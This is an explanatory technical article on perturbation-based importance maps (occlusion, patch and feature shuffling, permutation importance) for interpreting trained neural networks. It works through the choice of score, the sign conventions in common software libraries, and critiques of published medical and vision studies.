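# Perturbation-based importance maps: occlusion, shuffling and what they show about a trained network

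## What an importance map measures

A perturbation-based importance map shows how strongly a neural network's output responds to changes in each part of an input. To make one for a photograph, a researcher covers or alters a small patch, runs the network again, records how much the output changed, and repeats this for patches across the whole image. The map displays each measurement at the location of its patch, usually as a color laid over the image. In 2013, Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus slid a gray square across photographs, an early version of the method that is still common. Other versions blur the patch, fill it with something plausible or shuffle its pixels. The same procedure works on text, DNA sequences, brain scans and tables of numbers.

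### The network as a fixed function

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic operations. Training sets the constants in these operations, which then stay fixed. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2020) therefore treats a trained network simply as a function $f: \mathbb{R}^d \to \mathbb{R}$, which takes $d$ numbers and returns one. For VGG-16, a much-studied image classifier, the input is a photograph of 224 × 224 = 50,176 pixels, each with three color values.

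The one number that comes out is the *score*. A classifier has one output per class, so somebody has to choose which number to watch, and there are three usual candidates. The network's raw output for a class is that class's *logit*, which Samek and colleagues read as the amount of evidence for or against the class. *Softmax* turns all the logits $z_k$ into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

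The *loss* measures how wrong the output is, given the correct label. For classifiers it is usually $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the network assigns to the correct class. This is 0 when $p = 1$ and grows without limit as $p$ falls toward 0.

The choice matters more than it may seem to. Suppose a three-class network gives a photograph of a dog the logits 2 (dog), 1 (wolf) and 0 (cat). The dog probability is then 0.67 and the loss 0.41. Three imaginary patches would come out like this:

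| What covering the patch does | Drop in dog logit | Drop in dog probability | Increase in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog logit falls from 2 to 1 | 1 | 0.24 | 0.45 |
| Wolf logit rises from 1 to 2 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| All three logits fall by 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

*A New Method to Visualize Deep Neural Networks* (2016) points out that, with softmax, a class can lose probability because the evidence for it has gone or because another class's score has risen. The later version of that paper, *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions* (2017), gives the example of an elephant photograph for which the network's top three classes were all elephant subspecies. The maps for the three logits looked much alike, since the same features identify any elephant. The probability maps differed, and they showed that the ears distinguished one subspecies from the others.

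That might suggest always using probabilities when the question is why the network chose one class over another, and logits when the question is what in the picture counts toward a class at all. I.e. neither is the "right" score. Logits do have an awkward property, though. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, and *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) points out that two training runs can therefore produce networks with identical probabilities and very different logit gradients. (The paper is about gradients, but the same arithmetic applies to covering a patch.)

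### From windows to a map

The part of the input that changes in one run is the *window*: a square of pixels, say, or a stretch of a sequence. The content that goes into it is the *fill*, and the distance the window moves between one run and the next is the *stride*. Write $W$ for the window and $\tilde{x}_W$ for the input $x$ after the fill has replaced whatever $W$ held. The *importance value* of the window is

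$$I(W) = f(x) - f(\tilde{x}_W)$$

and the *importance map* is the set of these values laid out at the positions of their windows. If the score is a loss, the two terms swap places, so that a positive value still means the network did worse without the original content. Other names for the map are attribution map, heatmap and saliency map, although many authors keep "saliency map" for maps made from gradients.

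For example, a photograph divided into quarters might have a dog logit of 5.0. Covering the quarter with the dog's head lowers the logit to 1.8, covering its back lowers it to 4.4, covering grass leaves it at 5.0, and covering a cat raises it to 5.7. The importance values are 3.2, 0.6, 0 and −0.7.

A positive value means that the original content raised the score compared with the fill, and a negative value means that it lowered the score. In *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) found that deleting pixels with negative values from images of handwritten digits increased the output for the target digit. A value of zero means only that the score did not change when this fill was used in this window and everything else was left in place. The network may still use the grass, for instance if another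 patch of grass supplies the same evidence.

The four values add up to 3.1, not the original score, and the formula doesn't require any particular total. Ancona and colleagues proved that the effect of removing any group of features together equals the sum of their separate values only when the model behaves linearly.

### One input or a whole dataset

So far the map belongs to one photograph. Many published importance figures describe a model's behavior over a whole dataset instead, and most of them, according to *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* (2024), are plain averages of values from single inputs:

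$$\bar{I}_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} I_j(x_i)$$

where $I_j(x_i)$ is the importance value of feature $j$ on input $x_i$. Shuffling a feature's values between examples and measuring the rise in average loss gives a figure of this sort.

An average importance can hide effects that differ between observations. If replacing an applicant's age in a loan model lowers the score by 2 for half the applicants and raises it by 2 for the rest, the average importance of age is 0, even though age affects every applicant's score. Averaging the absolute values gives 2 but loses the direction of the effects. *Visualizing the Feature Importance for Black Box Models* (2018) addresses this by plotting a separate curve for each observation, so readers can see which observations contribute most to the average and whether their curves are similar.

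Photographs pose a more basic problem because a position has no fixed meaning. The top left corner holds an ear in one picture and sky in the next, so averaging maps by position mostly measures where photographers put things. Averaging makes more sense for a table, where a column is always the same variable, or for brain scans that software has aligned to a common template.

### Finite changes and gradients

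Replacing fur with gray is a large change. Gradient maps, the main alternative, measure the effect of an infinitesimal one. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, took the derivative of a class's logit with respect to every pixel, evaluated at the photograph in question:

$$w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

Here $S_c$ is the logit of class $c$, $I$ is the image and $I_0$ is the photograph. At each pixel, the map shows the absolute value of the derivative, or the largest of the three absolute values if the image is in color. A single backward pass through the network computes all the derivatives.

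Gradients and occlusion can rank inputs in opposite orders, even in a linear model. Ancona and colleagues use a forecast of capital from two investments, $C = 1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$, with $100,000 in the first and $1,000 in the second. The gradients are 1.05 and 10, so the second investment ranks far higher, and an extra dollar adds more to the forecast if it goes there. Setting each investment to zero in turn lowers the forecast by $105,000 and $10,000, so the first ranks higher because it contributes most of the total.

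The disagreement is starker where a function is flat. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a one-input network, $f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$, where ReLU is an operation that turns negative numbers into 0 and leaves the rest alone. Between 0 and 1 the output equals $x$, and from 1 onward it stays at 1 (the function has *saturated*). Take the input $x = 2$ and the fill 0:

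- The importance value is $f(2) - f(0) = 1 - 0 = 1$, so the entire score disappears with the input.
- The gradient at $x = 2$ is 0, so a gradient map shows nothing there.

Ancona and colleagues also show that, with a fill of 0, the importance value of a single feature equals the feature's value times the average gradient between 0 and that value. In the flat example, the feature's value is 2, and the slope is 1 over the first half of the range and 0 over the second. The average slope is therefore ½, and the importance value is 2 × ½ = 1.

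When a classifier is confident, the gradient of its output probability is often close to zero, even if covering the object would change that probability a lot. With two classes and a logit lead of 10, softmax gives a probability of 0.99995, and the slope of that probability with respect to the lead is about 0.00005. If covering the object turns the lead into a deficit of 2, the probability drops to 0.12.

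A finite change doesn't always solve the problem, however. In the one-input network, a fill of 1.5 would have stayed on the flat stretch and given an importance value of 0, just like the gradient. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) describes a network with two inputs, both equal to 1, whose output stops rising once their sum reaches 1. Setting either input to 0 leaves the sum at 1, so both get an importance value of 0.

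Gradients can also mislead in the opposite way, by being large where little is happening. Samek and colleagues fed VGG-16 consecutive video frames of an athlete lifting a barbell. The gradient of the "barbell" output fluctuated much faster than the output itself, so a map built directly on that gradient is noisy too.

Overall, the gradient suits the question of how to nudge an input so as to move the output, and the finite change suits the question of what the present content contributes compared with some stand-in. (Ancona and colleagues call these "local" and "global" attribution. Elsewhere those words usually mean one input and a whole dataset, which is a separate distinction.)

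### Why people make these maps

The procedure uses only a model's outputs, so it works on models whose internals are secret or unfamiliar, and on models that are not neural networks. It is also easy to understand. Thibeau-Sutre, Collin and colleagues (2022) note in *Interpretability of Machine Learning Methods Applied to Neuroimaging* that people can try it on themselves, since a person also fails to recognize a picture when the part they need is hidden.

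Occlusion requires one run of the network per window. Testing a photograph one pixel at a time on VGG-16 takes 50,176 runs plus one for the original, while a gradient map takes a single backward pass. *Bridging Human and Model Attention* (2026) reports that going pixel by pixel can take up to several hours per image. Larger windows and longer strides greatly reduce the number of runs.

An importance map shows which parts of an input a prediction is sensitive to, and sometimes these lie outside the object being classified. Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues describe a case in which maps for the label "chocolate sauce" highlighted the spoon, because pictures of chocolate sauce in the ImageNet photo collection often contained one. In another case, researchers deliberately trained a classifier on wolves in snow and huskies without snow, and a perturbation method then showed that the classifier relied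 on the snow.

The husky case also shows why researchers need to state which score they used. When the network calls a husky in snow a wolf, covering the snow should lower the "wolf" logit, so the snow gets a positive importance value. If the score is instead the loss for the correct label, "husky", covering the snow should reduce the loss, so the snow gets a negative value. In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) make the general point that a prediction score measures what pushes the output up or down, while a loss measures what makes it more or less correct.

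Sensitivity is a weaker claim than it sounds, and how far it supports a causal interpretation needs a longer discussion. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, warn against simply equating sensitivity with causation.

### Four choices behind every map

Sarpong and Commey also cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks, where the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They conclude that every method makes assumptions and that authors should publish their assumptions alongside the map. Covert and colleagues had earlier sorted 26 methods by three choices: how a method removes information, which model behavior it measures and how it summarizes the results. For maps made with windows, it helps to count the window as a fourth choice.

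Defining the *score* can require more than choosing a class. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026) studies networks that detect floods in radar images and output a probability for every pixel. For these networks, the user has to pick both a class and an area of the output to measure. The method excludes the perturbed pixels from that area because their probabilities may change most and would bias the result.

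The *window* (its shape, size and stride) and the *perturbation* (the fill, or the kind of shuffling) determine which altered inputs the network receives. The *way of combining results* turns many runs into one map, and it need not involve subtraction. For example, RISE, which *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) includes in its benchmark, hides a random set of pixels in each of thousands of runs. It then gives each pixel roughly the average score over the runs in which that pixel stayed visible.

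Butkus, Gupta and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Growing a Neural Network in Breadth, Depth, and Time*, state all four choices for maps of small networks that classify 32 × 32 images:

- Score: the predicted probability of the correct class.
- Window: 5 × 5 pixels with stride 1. If every window lies fully inside the image, that makes 28 × 28 = 784 windows.
- Perturbation: weak random noise added to the pixel values, followed by clipping to the range from 0 to 1.
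- Combination: each pixel gets the average importance value of all the windows that contain it, which is 25 windows in the middle of the image and only one at a corner.

One study used the maps to test whether penalizing depth changes what a network relies on. Heavily penalized networks relied on evidence spread across the image, while less constrained ones relied on parts such as a dog's face. The case for depth as the cause is weak, because penalizing width also spread the maps out, and the trend with depth was small among networks of equal accuracy.

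The perturbation in this study added noise and also clipped pixel values at 0. On the scale used, 0 stands for the average color, so the clipping turned every darker-than-average pixel into the average color. Butkus and colleagues acknowledge that this effect dominates and that the noise acts as a partial occlusion. Repeating the experiment with the same noise but without the clipping would probably produce a different map.

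## Occlusion: covering one window at a time

Occlusion overwrites the window with a fill, usually one flat color, and leaves the rest of the input alone. The full procedure is:

1. Run the network on the original input and record the score.
2. Place the window at its first position, often the top left corner, and overwrite its contents with the fill.
3. Run the network again and subtract the new score from the original one.
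4. Restore the original content, move the window by the stride, and repeat until the windows have covered the whole input.
5. Assign the differences to pixels.

The last step leaves some freedom. Munroe, da Silva and colleagues (2024), in *Applications of interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging*, describe a version that assigns each difference to the location of its patch. If that means the window's center, the result is a grid of values that software can stretch to the size of the image. The other common option gives every pixel the average over all the windows that contain it:

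$$M(p) = \frac{1}{n_p}\sum_{W \ni p} I(W)$$

where $n_p$ is the number of windows containing pixel $p$.

Take a row of five pixels, a window three pixels wide and a stride of 1. Suppose the network uses only pixel 4, and covering it lowers the score by 3. The three windows (pixels 1–3, 2–4 and 3–5) then have importance values of 0, 3 and 3, which produce these maps:

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 | Pixel 5 |
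|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value at the window's center | none | 0 | 3 | 3 | none |
| Average over windows | 0 | 1.5 | 2 | 3 | 3 |

Neither map singles out pixel 4. Averaging gives pixel 5 an equally high value, because the only window that contains pixel 5 also contains pixel 4. A high value at a pixel therefore means that covering the area around it mattered, but not necessarily that the pixel itself did.

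### The object or its surroundings?

The best-known occlusion experiment dates from shortly after neural networks began to win image classification contests. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus asked whether such a network finds the object in a photograph or just uses the surrounding context. For instance, a network might recognize boats by the water around them.

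Their network had eight layers and had learned 1,000 classes from 1.3 million ImageNet photographs. They moved a gray square across three test photographs and recorded three things at each position. (They give neither the size of the square nor the stride.)

- **Layer-5 activity.** Layer 5 is the last convolutional layer. It contains 256 *feature maps*, each of which is a grid of numbers showing where in the image a particular learned pattern occurs. Zeiler and Fergus chose the feature map that responded most strongly to the uncovered photograph and added up its activity over all locations.
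- **Correct-class probability.** This is the probability, after softmax, of the photograph's true label.
- **Most probable class.** This is the label the network would give with the square in that position, so the map consists of names instead of amounts.

The first photograph shows a Pomeranian with a tennis ball. The strongest layer-5 feature responded to the dog's face, and covering the face reduced the feature's activity and the probability of "Pomeranian". The top label stayed "Pomeranian" for most positions of the square, but it became "tennis ball" when the square hid the face and left the ball visible.

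In the second image, labeled "car wheel", the strongest feature responded to text on the car, while the probability of "car wheel" was most sensitive to the wheel. The third shows an Afghan hound among several other objects, including people. There the strongest feature responded to faces, while the probability of "Afghan hound" depended on the dog. That probability was low throughout, with a color scale that ends at 0.25, and the top label changed among ten classes, including "mortarboard" and "ice lolly", as the square moved.

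Zeiler and Fergus explain the hound's disagreement by noting that the classifier uses multiple feature maps, and the same explanation fits the car. The strongest feature need not be the one with the largest influence on the correct class. As a simplified illustration, suppose the "car wheel" logit is 0.1 times the activity of a text feature plus 1 times the activity of a wheel feature, and the activities are 10 and 4. Covering the text removes the strongest feature entirely but lowers the logit by only 1. Covering the wheel leaves the text feature untouched and lowers the logit by 4. (In the real network, the output passes through two more layers before softmax, so the weights aren't this simple.)

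The two maps don't contradict each other, because they use different scores and the layer-5 map is about one feature. Zeiler and Fergus included it mainly to check another of their methods, which reconstructs the image pattern that excites a feature. When the square covered the reconstructed pattern, the feature's activity fell sharply, as it should if the reconstruction is right.

They concluded that "the model is localizing the objects within the scene". The evidence for this is good in these photographs, because hiding the object sharply lowered the probability of the correct class. This refutes the claim that the network only ever uses context.

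Three photographs aren't enough to estimate how often the network relies on the object. Zeiler and Fergus don't explain how they chose them, so cherry-picking is hard to rule out. Even if the photographs were chosen at random, a network that relied on the object in only 40% of photographs would do so in all three about 6% of the time (0.4³ = 0.064). The experiment also doesn't show that context was irrelevant, since the square hid only one part of it at a time.

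### The same part in five dogs

The 2013 version of the paper contains a second occlusion experiment, which Zeiler and Fergus left out of the 2014 conference version. It tested whether the network implicitly learns to match a part in one image, such as a left eye, with the same part in another. Convolutional networks have no explicit mechanism for doing this.

They drew five photographs of dogs facing the camera at random and masked the same part of the face in each: the right eye, the left eye or the nose. As a comparison, they masked random parts of the dogs. For each image $i$ they took the list of feature values at layer $l$ before and after masking, and subtracted:

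$$\epsilon_i^l = x_i^l - \tilde{x}_i^l$$

They then kept only the signs of these changes and compared every pair of images:

$$\Delta_l = \sum_{i \neq j} H\big(\text{sign}(\epsilon_i^l),\ \text{sign}(\epsilon_j^l)\big)$$

$H$ is the *Hamming distance*, the number of places in which two lists differ. For example, (+, 0, −, +) and (+, +, −, +) differ in one place out of four, a distance of 1, or 0.25 as a fraction. If hiding the left eye pushes the same features up and the same features down in every dog, the distances are small. The published results are averages, apparently expressed as fractions of this kind:

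| | Right eye | Left eye | Nose | Random part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 5 | 0.067 ± 0.007 | 0.069 ± 0.007 | 0.079 ± 0.017 | 0.107 ± 0.017 |
| Layer 7 | 0.069 ± 0.015 | 0.068 ± 0.013 | 0.069 ± 0.011 | 0.073 ± 0.014 |

At layer 5, masking an eye changed the features more consistently than masking a random part. The result for the nose is less clear, since its error range overlaps the one for random parts. At layer 7 the gap shrinks to 0.004 or 0.005, well within the error ranges. Zeiler and Fergus suggest this might be because the upper layers are separating dog breeds.

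The experiment gives some evidence for correspondence at layer 5 in frontal pictures of dogs. It can't show whether the same holds for other poses or objects, and the five dogs provide only ten distinct pairs, which aren't independent because each dog appears in four of them.

Some of the gap between eye masks and random masks could also come from eye masks changing fewer features. Two random lists of pluses and minuses would differ in about half their places, so 0.107 for random parts is already very low, presumably because many features didn't change at all and unchanged features count as agreement. If hiding an eye changes 3% of the features in each dog, two dogs can differ in at most 6% of places, even if the changes have nothing in common. The table doesn't include the number of changed features.

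Researchers still apply occlusion to internal features. *Interpreting V1 Population Activity via Image-Neural Latent Representation Alignment* (2026), a study of the first visual area of the brain's cortex, uses it to find which part of an image a model's features respond to. The method fades a small soft-edged spot toward the local average brightness, moves it in steps of 2 pixels, and measures how far the whole list of features shifts. Because it doesn't measure a class score, the map can show where the features are sensitive but not what they are evidence for.

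### Logits or probabilities

When the Pomeranian's face disappeared, the tennis ball took over. A picture with two recognizable objects is also the easiest place to see how the choice of score changes a map. Suppose a network has three classes and gives a photograph like that one the logits 4 (dog), 3 (ball) and 0 (other). The dog probability is

$$\frac{e^4}{e^4 + e^3 + e^0} = \frac{54.6}{75.7} = 0.72$$

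Now cover the ball, which lowers the ball logit to 0, or cover the dog, which lowers the dog logit to 1:

| Covered | Logits (dog, ball, other) | Dog probability | Importance, dog logit | Importance, dog probability | Importance, dog's lead over ball |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4, 3, 0 | 0.72 | | | |
| Ball | 4, 0, 0 | 0.96 | 0 | −0.24 | −3 |
| Dog | 1, 3, 0 | 0.11 | 3 | 0.61 | 3 |

Both maps are correct in this example. The ball is blank on the logit map because covering it did not change the evidence for a dog, and it has a negative value on the probability map because it contains evidence for a competing label.

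For small changes, the calculus of softmax gives the exact mixture:

$$\Delta p_c \approx p_c\Big(\Delta z_c - \sum_k p_k\, \Delta z_k\Big)$$

With the numbers above, the change in the dog probability is roughly 0.20 times the change in the dog logit, minus 0.19 times the change in the ball logit, minus 0.01 times the change in the third logit. A probability map therefore combines the logit maps of all the classes. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) proves a similar result for Grad-CAM, a method that builds coarse maps from gradients in a late layer. The formula is only reliable for small changes, and occlusion makes larger ones. For example, it predicts that covering the ball adds 0.57 to the dog probability, but the true increase is 0.24.

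The two scores can even move in opposite directions. If covering a patch lowers the dog logit from 4 to 3.5 and the ball logit from 3 to 1, the dog probability rises from 0.72 to 0.90. The importance value is +0.5 for the logit and −0.18 for the probability. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) gives this possibility as a reason for switching from logits to probabilities in tests on 300 sentences, which score the model's output for a particular next word. It argues that a drop in one logit may be mostly a shift shared by the whole vocabulary, which softmax cancels.

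The way networks learn gives a further argument for using probabilities. The usual loss function takes logits as its input but applies softmax internally, so training rewards only good probabilities. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* considers the view that logits are the network's real outputs and probabilities just a convenient display. To be consistent, this view would need a loss that compares logits with target logits.

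This argument is only partly convincing as a guide to reading maps. Training does fix only the probabilities, but a large change in the evidence can have little effect on a probability close to 1. In the earlier example of a two-class network with a logit lead of 10, if covering a patch halves the lead, the probability falls only from 0.99995 to 0.993, so the probability map would be almost blank at that patch.

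The loss, $-\ln p$, adds little when $p$ is close to 1, and it always ranks single windows in the same order as the drop in probability. The original probability is the same for every window, so the window that leaves the lowest probability causes both the largest drop in probability and the largest rise in loss. Averaging over overlapping windows can still make the two scores rank pixels differently. With gradient-based methods, the choice of score can change the ranking even without averaging. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) compared how one such method ranked the words and word fragments of a prompt under different scores for the same output. The rank correlation was 0.57 between logit and log-probability, 0.62 between logit and probability, and 0.47 between log-probability and probability.

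The dog logit is useful for finding anything that counts toward "dog", as long as shifts common to all the logits are small. The probability is useful for finding what would change the network's confidence. The difference between the dog and ball logits is usually better than the probability for finding why the network preferred "dog" to "ball", because shared shifts cancel and the difference doesn't flatten out when the network is confident.

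When a picture contains several objects, making at least a logit map and a probability map is useful, because a region that is blank on the logit map and negative on the probability map probably supports a rival class.

### Signs and software

In current software, a high value can mean either that a region is important or that it isn't. MATLAB's *occlusionSensitivity* function subtracts the score on the covered input from the original score, so positive values mark regions that support the class. For classifiers, it uses the softmax output. By default, the window is 20% of the input size, the stride is 10%, and the fill is the average of each color channel. The function then enlarges the resulting grid to the size of the image.

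MONAI, a library for medical imaging, maps the probability that remains when a region is covered, without subtracting it from the original. *Low* values therefore mark the important regions, as they did in the correct-class maps of Zeiler and Fergus. If the original probability is 0.9 and covering a tumor leaves 0.2, MATLAB's convention gives the tumor 0.7 and MONAI's gives it 0.2. MONAI's documentation describes important regions as having "more negative" values, which is confusing because probabilities can't fall below 0. MONAI also returns a map of the most probable class.

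The source code in MONAI's developer documentation applies softmax only if the *input* has more than one channel. For a grayscale scan, it applies a sigmoid function, $1/(1+e^{-z})$, to each class's logit separately, even if the network has three classes. In the dog-and-ball example, the dog "probability" would then be 0.98 with or without the ball. Such a map behaves like a logit map, although its values look like probabilities.

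Captum, a PyTorch library, scores each pixel by averaging the differences over all windows that contain it. Its description of the method doesn't give the direction of the "difference in output", so a user should check the sign on a region whose effect is obvious. The default fill is 0, which is a different color for different networks. PyTorch's tutorial *Model Interpretability using Captum* uses a 45 × 45 window and a stride of 9 on photographs whose average color has been shifted to 0, so the fill is gray. For a network that takes raw pixel values, it would be black.

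*Mammo-AGE*, which estimates the age of breast tissue from mammograms, uses the reversed subtraction that suits error scores. Its maps show how much covering a region increases the average error, but not whether the estimate became too high or too low. Suppose the network estimates 50 for a woman of 52, and covering a region changes the estimate to 55. The error rises from 2 years to 3, so the region's importance is 1, even though the estimate changes by 5 years.

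### Occlusion in recent medical research

Occlusion remains common in research on medical images, and *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) gives prostate cancer as one example. Many studies closely follow the 2013 method. *Explainable ensemble transfer learning for skin lesion classification with multi-method explainability validation* slides a gray 28 × 28 square across 224 × 224 images with a stride of 14 and plots the drop in the probability of the predicted class. This gives 225 windows (15 × 15), and every pixel away from the edges lies in four of them.

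*Deep learning-based prediction of cerebral white matter hyperintensity burden* describes networks that use scans of the neck arteries to predict bright patches in the brain's white matter. In people who had such patches, covering the carotid arteries consistently caused large drops in the predicted probability. The effect was stronger in one of the two networks shown, but in both the most sensitive areas lay around the arteries. This is good evidence that the predictions depend on the part of the scan containing the arteries. It doesn't show which property of the arteries matters, since covering them removes their width, shape and brightness together.

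Jovovic, Popovic and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning Discrimination of Colorectal Cancer using Retinal Fundus Photographs*, trained a network on photographs of the retina, half of them from people with colorectal cancer. On test images, the network gave a randomly chosen cancer case a higher score than a randomly chosen control about 94.5% of the time. To see which parts of the retina mattered, they covered one patch at a time and recorded the change in the predicted cancer probability. They then rescaled each map to run from 0 to 1, averaged the maps across patients and calculated what percentage of the total fell in two regions, one around the center of the retina and one around the optic disc.

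The rescaling makes these percentages hard to interpret. It replaces each value $v$ by

$$\frac{v - v_{\min}}{v_{\max} - v_{\min}}$$

so a map with the values −0.2, 0 and 0.3 becomes 0, 0.4 and 1. A patch that had no effect now has a value of 0.4, and a patch that counted against the diagnosis has a value of 0. A map with the values −0.002, 0 and 0.003 becomes exactly the same, although the network barely reacted to anything. Since patches without any effect can add to the total, a region's percentage depends partly on its area. Jovovic and colleagues present the percentages only as approximate descriptions, for a different reason: they didn't align the photographs or locate the optic disc in each one. Sarpong and Commey ask authors to state whether they have normalized a map or removed its signs. For comparisons between patients, it would be better to publish the original signed values as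 well.

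## Shuffling: three operations under one name

Occlusion needs a fill, and somebody has to pick it. Shuffling avoids that choice by reusing content that is already in the data. Unfortunately, researchers use the word for at least three different operations:

| Operation | What moves | What survives | What is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Across-example shuffling | The content of one window, or the values of one feature, moves between inputs | The set of contents that occur at that position in the dataset | The link between that content, the rest of its input and the label |
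| Within-window shuffling | Pixels or letters move around inside one window | The window's average and its set of values | The arrangement inside the window, such as edges or letter order |
| Patch rearrangement | Whole patches move around inside one input | The inside of every patch | The layout of the patches, and anything that crosses a patch border |

Suppose the window contains a dog's face. Across-example shuffling replaces the face with whatever another photograph has in that spot. Within-window shuffling turns it into speckle. Patch rearrangement keeps the face but might move it to where the tail was. If a paper mentions only "shuffling patches", the phrase could refer to any of these operations.

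### Exchanging values between examples

Leo Breiman introduced across-example shuffling as a measure of importance in 2001, in a paper on random forests (models that combine many decision trees). The measure is now known as *permutation importance*. It compares a trained model's average loss before and after shuffling one feature's values among the examples, with all other features left in place. For $n$ labeled examples and $B$ repeated shuffles, the importance of feature $j$ is

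$$\text{PI}_j = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\left[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L\big(y_i,\, f(\tilde{x}_i^{(j,b)})\big)\right] - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L\big(y_i,\, f(x_i)\big)$$

where $L$ is the loss, $y_i$ is the correct label and $\tilde{x}_i^{(j,b)}$ is example $i$ with the value of feature $j$ that it received in shuffle $b$.

Take three examples whose feature values are 1, 2 and 3, with labels that are also 1, 2 and 3, and a model that simply outputs the feature. The original loss is 0. With squared error as the loss, the six possible shuffles give:

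| Feature values after shuffling | Average loss |
|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 0 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 0.67 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 0.67 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 2 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 2 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 2.67 |

The average is 1.33, twice the variance of the feature. More generally, if a linear model with weight $w_j$ on feature $j$ predicts every label perfectly, the average over all possible shuffles is $2 w_j^2\,\text{Var}(x_j)$. Permutation importance therefore depends on the dataset as well as the model. If every loan applicant in the dataset is 40 years old, shuffling their ages changes nothing, so age gets an importance of 0, even if the model would treat a 60-year-old very differently.

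Some papers use a ratio instead of a difference. *Performance of models for monitoring sustainable development goals from remote sensing* (2026), for example, divides the error after shuffling by the original error, so a feature with no effect scores 1. A rise in error from 1 to 3 and a rise from 10 to 12 are both differences of 2, but the ratios are 3 and 1.2. For a single model the choice doesn't affect the ranking of the features, because the original error is the same for all of them.

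The formula applies to a whole dataset, but *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) also mentions a version for a single input. This version replaces one feature with values drawn at random from the dataset, keeps the rest of the input fixed, and compares the expected loss with the original loss. If the feature is a window of an image, this amounts to occlusion with many different fills taken from other images.

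A value borrowed from another example is realistic on its own, but it may not fit the rest of the input. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026) gives the example of a shuffled dataset that lists some children as retired.

### The same position in another image

Cedro and Chlebus (2026), in *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, applied permutation importance to images. They wanted to know whether larger networks have better importance maps (mostly they don't), and compared five ways of making the maps for 11 networks. The shuffling method works as follows:

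1. Resize each image to 224 × 224 pixels and divide it into a 14 × 14 grid, which gives 196 patches of 16 × 16 pixels.
2. Choose one position in the grid and exchange the patches at that position among the images in a batch. Each patch stays whole.
3. Run the network on the altered images and record the change.
4. Repeat with new shuffles, average the changes, and give the result to all 256 pixels of the patch.

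Cedro and Chlebus compared the maps with regions that people had marked: infected areas in COVID X-rays, animals in pet photographs, and signs of pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) in other X-rays. For a marked region of $K$ pixels, they defined accuracy as the share of the map's $K$ highest-ranked pixels that lie inside the region. A random map's average accuracy would equal the fraction of the image that the region covers.

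| Images | Chance level | Accuracy of patch shuffling | Rank among the five methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID X-rays | 18.1% | 26–38% | Best for 9 of 11 networks |
| Pet photographs | 29.7% | 29–37% | Worst for 8 of 11 networks |
| Pneumothorax X-rays | 1.4% | 0.9–2.2% | Worst or tied for worst for 6 of 11 networks |

Averaged over the networks, accuracy is 32% on both the COVID X-rays and the pets, which is far above chance for the X-rays but barely above chance for the pets.

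I think alignment is a likely reason for this difference.

Chest X-rays all show similar anatomy in roughly the same place, so exchanging patches mostly replaces lung with lung. In pet photographs, where the content at a given position varies, a patch of wall can get a large importance value because its replacements contain ears, even if the wall contributed nothing. The study didn't test this explanation, and the datasets also differ in other ways, such as the size of the marked regions.

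The results for pneumothorax show that alignment isn't sufficient. The marked pneumothorax regions average 709 pixels, less than the area of three patches, so the grid may be too coarse. Cedro and Chlebus raise another possibility, that the networks use cues outside the marked regions. A correct map would then score badly, because the measure tests agreement with the human markings, not whether the map is right about the network.

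Cedro and Chlebus separately tested whether the maps depend on what the networks have learned. They reset the weights in ten randomly selected layers and calculated one minus the absolute correlation between the old and new maps. For patch shuffling, the result was between 0.56 and 0.99 for the networks tested, so the maps changed a lot.

Aligned brain scans and weather maps of a fixed region also suit across-example shuffling. Munroe and colleagues describe a related method for brain scans, the *Swap Test*. To explain why a network classified a scan as Alzheimer's disease, they paste one patch from the patient's scan into the same position in a healthy person's scan and record the change in output, averaged over several healthy scans.

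Unlike permutation importance, the Swap Test adds the patient's patch to a healthy scan instead of removing it from the patient's own, so it measures whether the patch can push the output toward the disease. It also chooses the other scan by its label. If half the people in a dataset have Alzheimer's, ordinary shuffling would take about half of the replacement patches from other patients, and many of those exchanges might barely change the output.

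### Shuffling captions instead of pixels

In ordinary photographs, it is more natural to ask about objects than positions. However, chairs vary in size, angle and location, and many rooms have none, so there is no simple way to exchange the pixels of chairs between photographs. Jabbour, Kondas and colleagues (2024), in *DEPICT*, get around this by shuffling captions:

1. Describe each test image with a caption that lists its concepts, such as "2 person, 1 couch".
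2. Generate a new image from each caption with a diffusion model (a type of image generator), and measure how well the classifier performs on these images.
3. Shuffle one concept among the captions, generate images again, and measure the performance again.
4. Repeat the shuffle and average the drops in performance.

Step 3 compares two sets of generated images, so flaws common to both partly cancel. The method still requires that the classifier work about as well on generated images as on real ones, and that changing one concept in a caption leave the other concepts in the image unchanged. Jabbour and colleagues check the second requirement with another classifier that detects the concepts.

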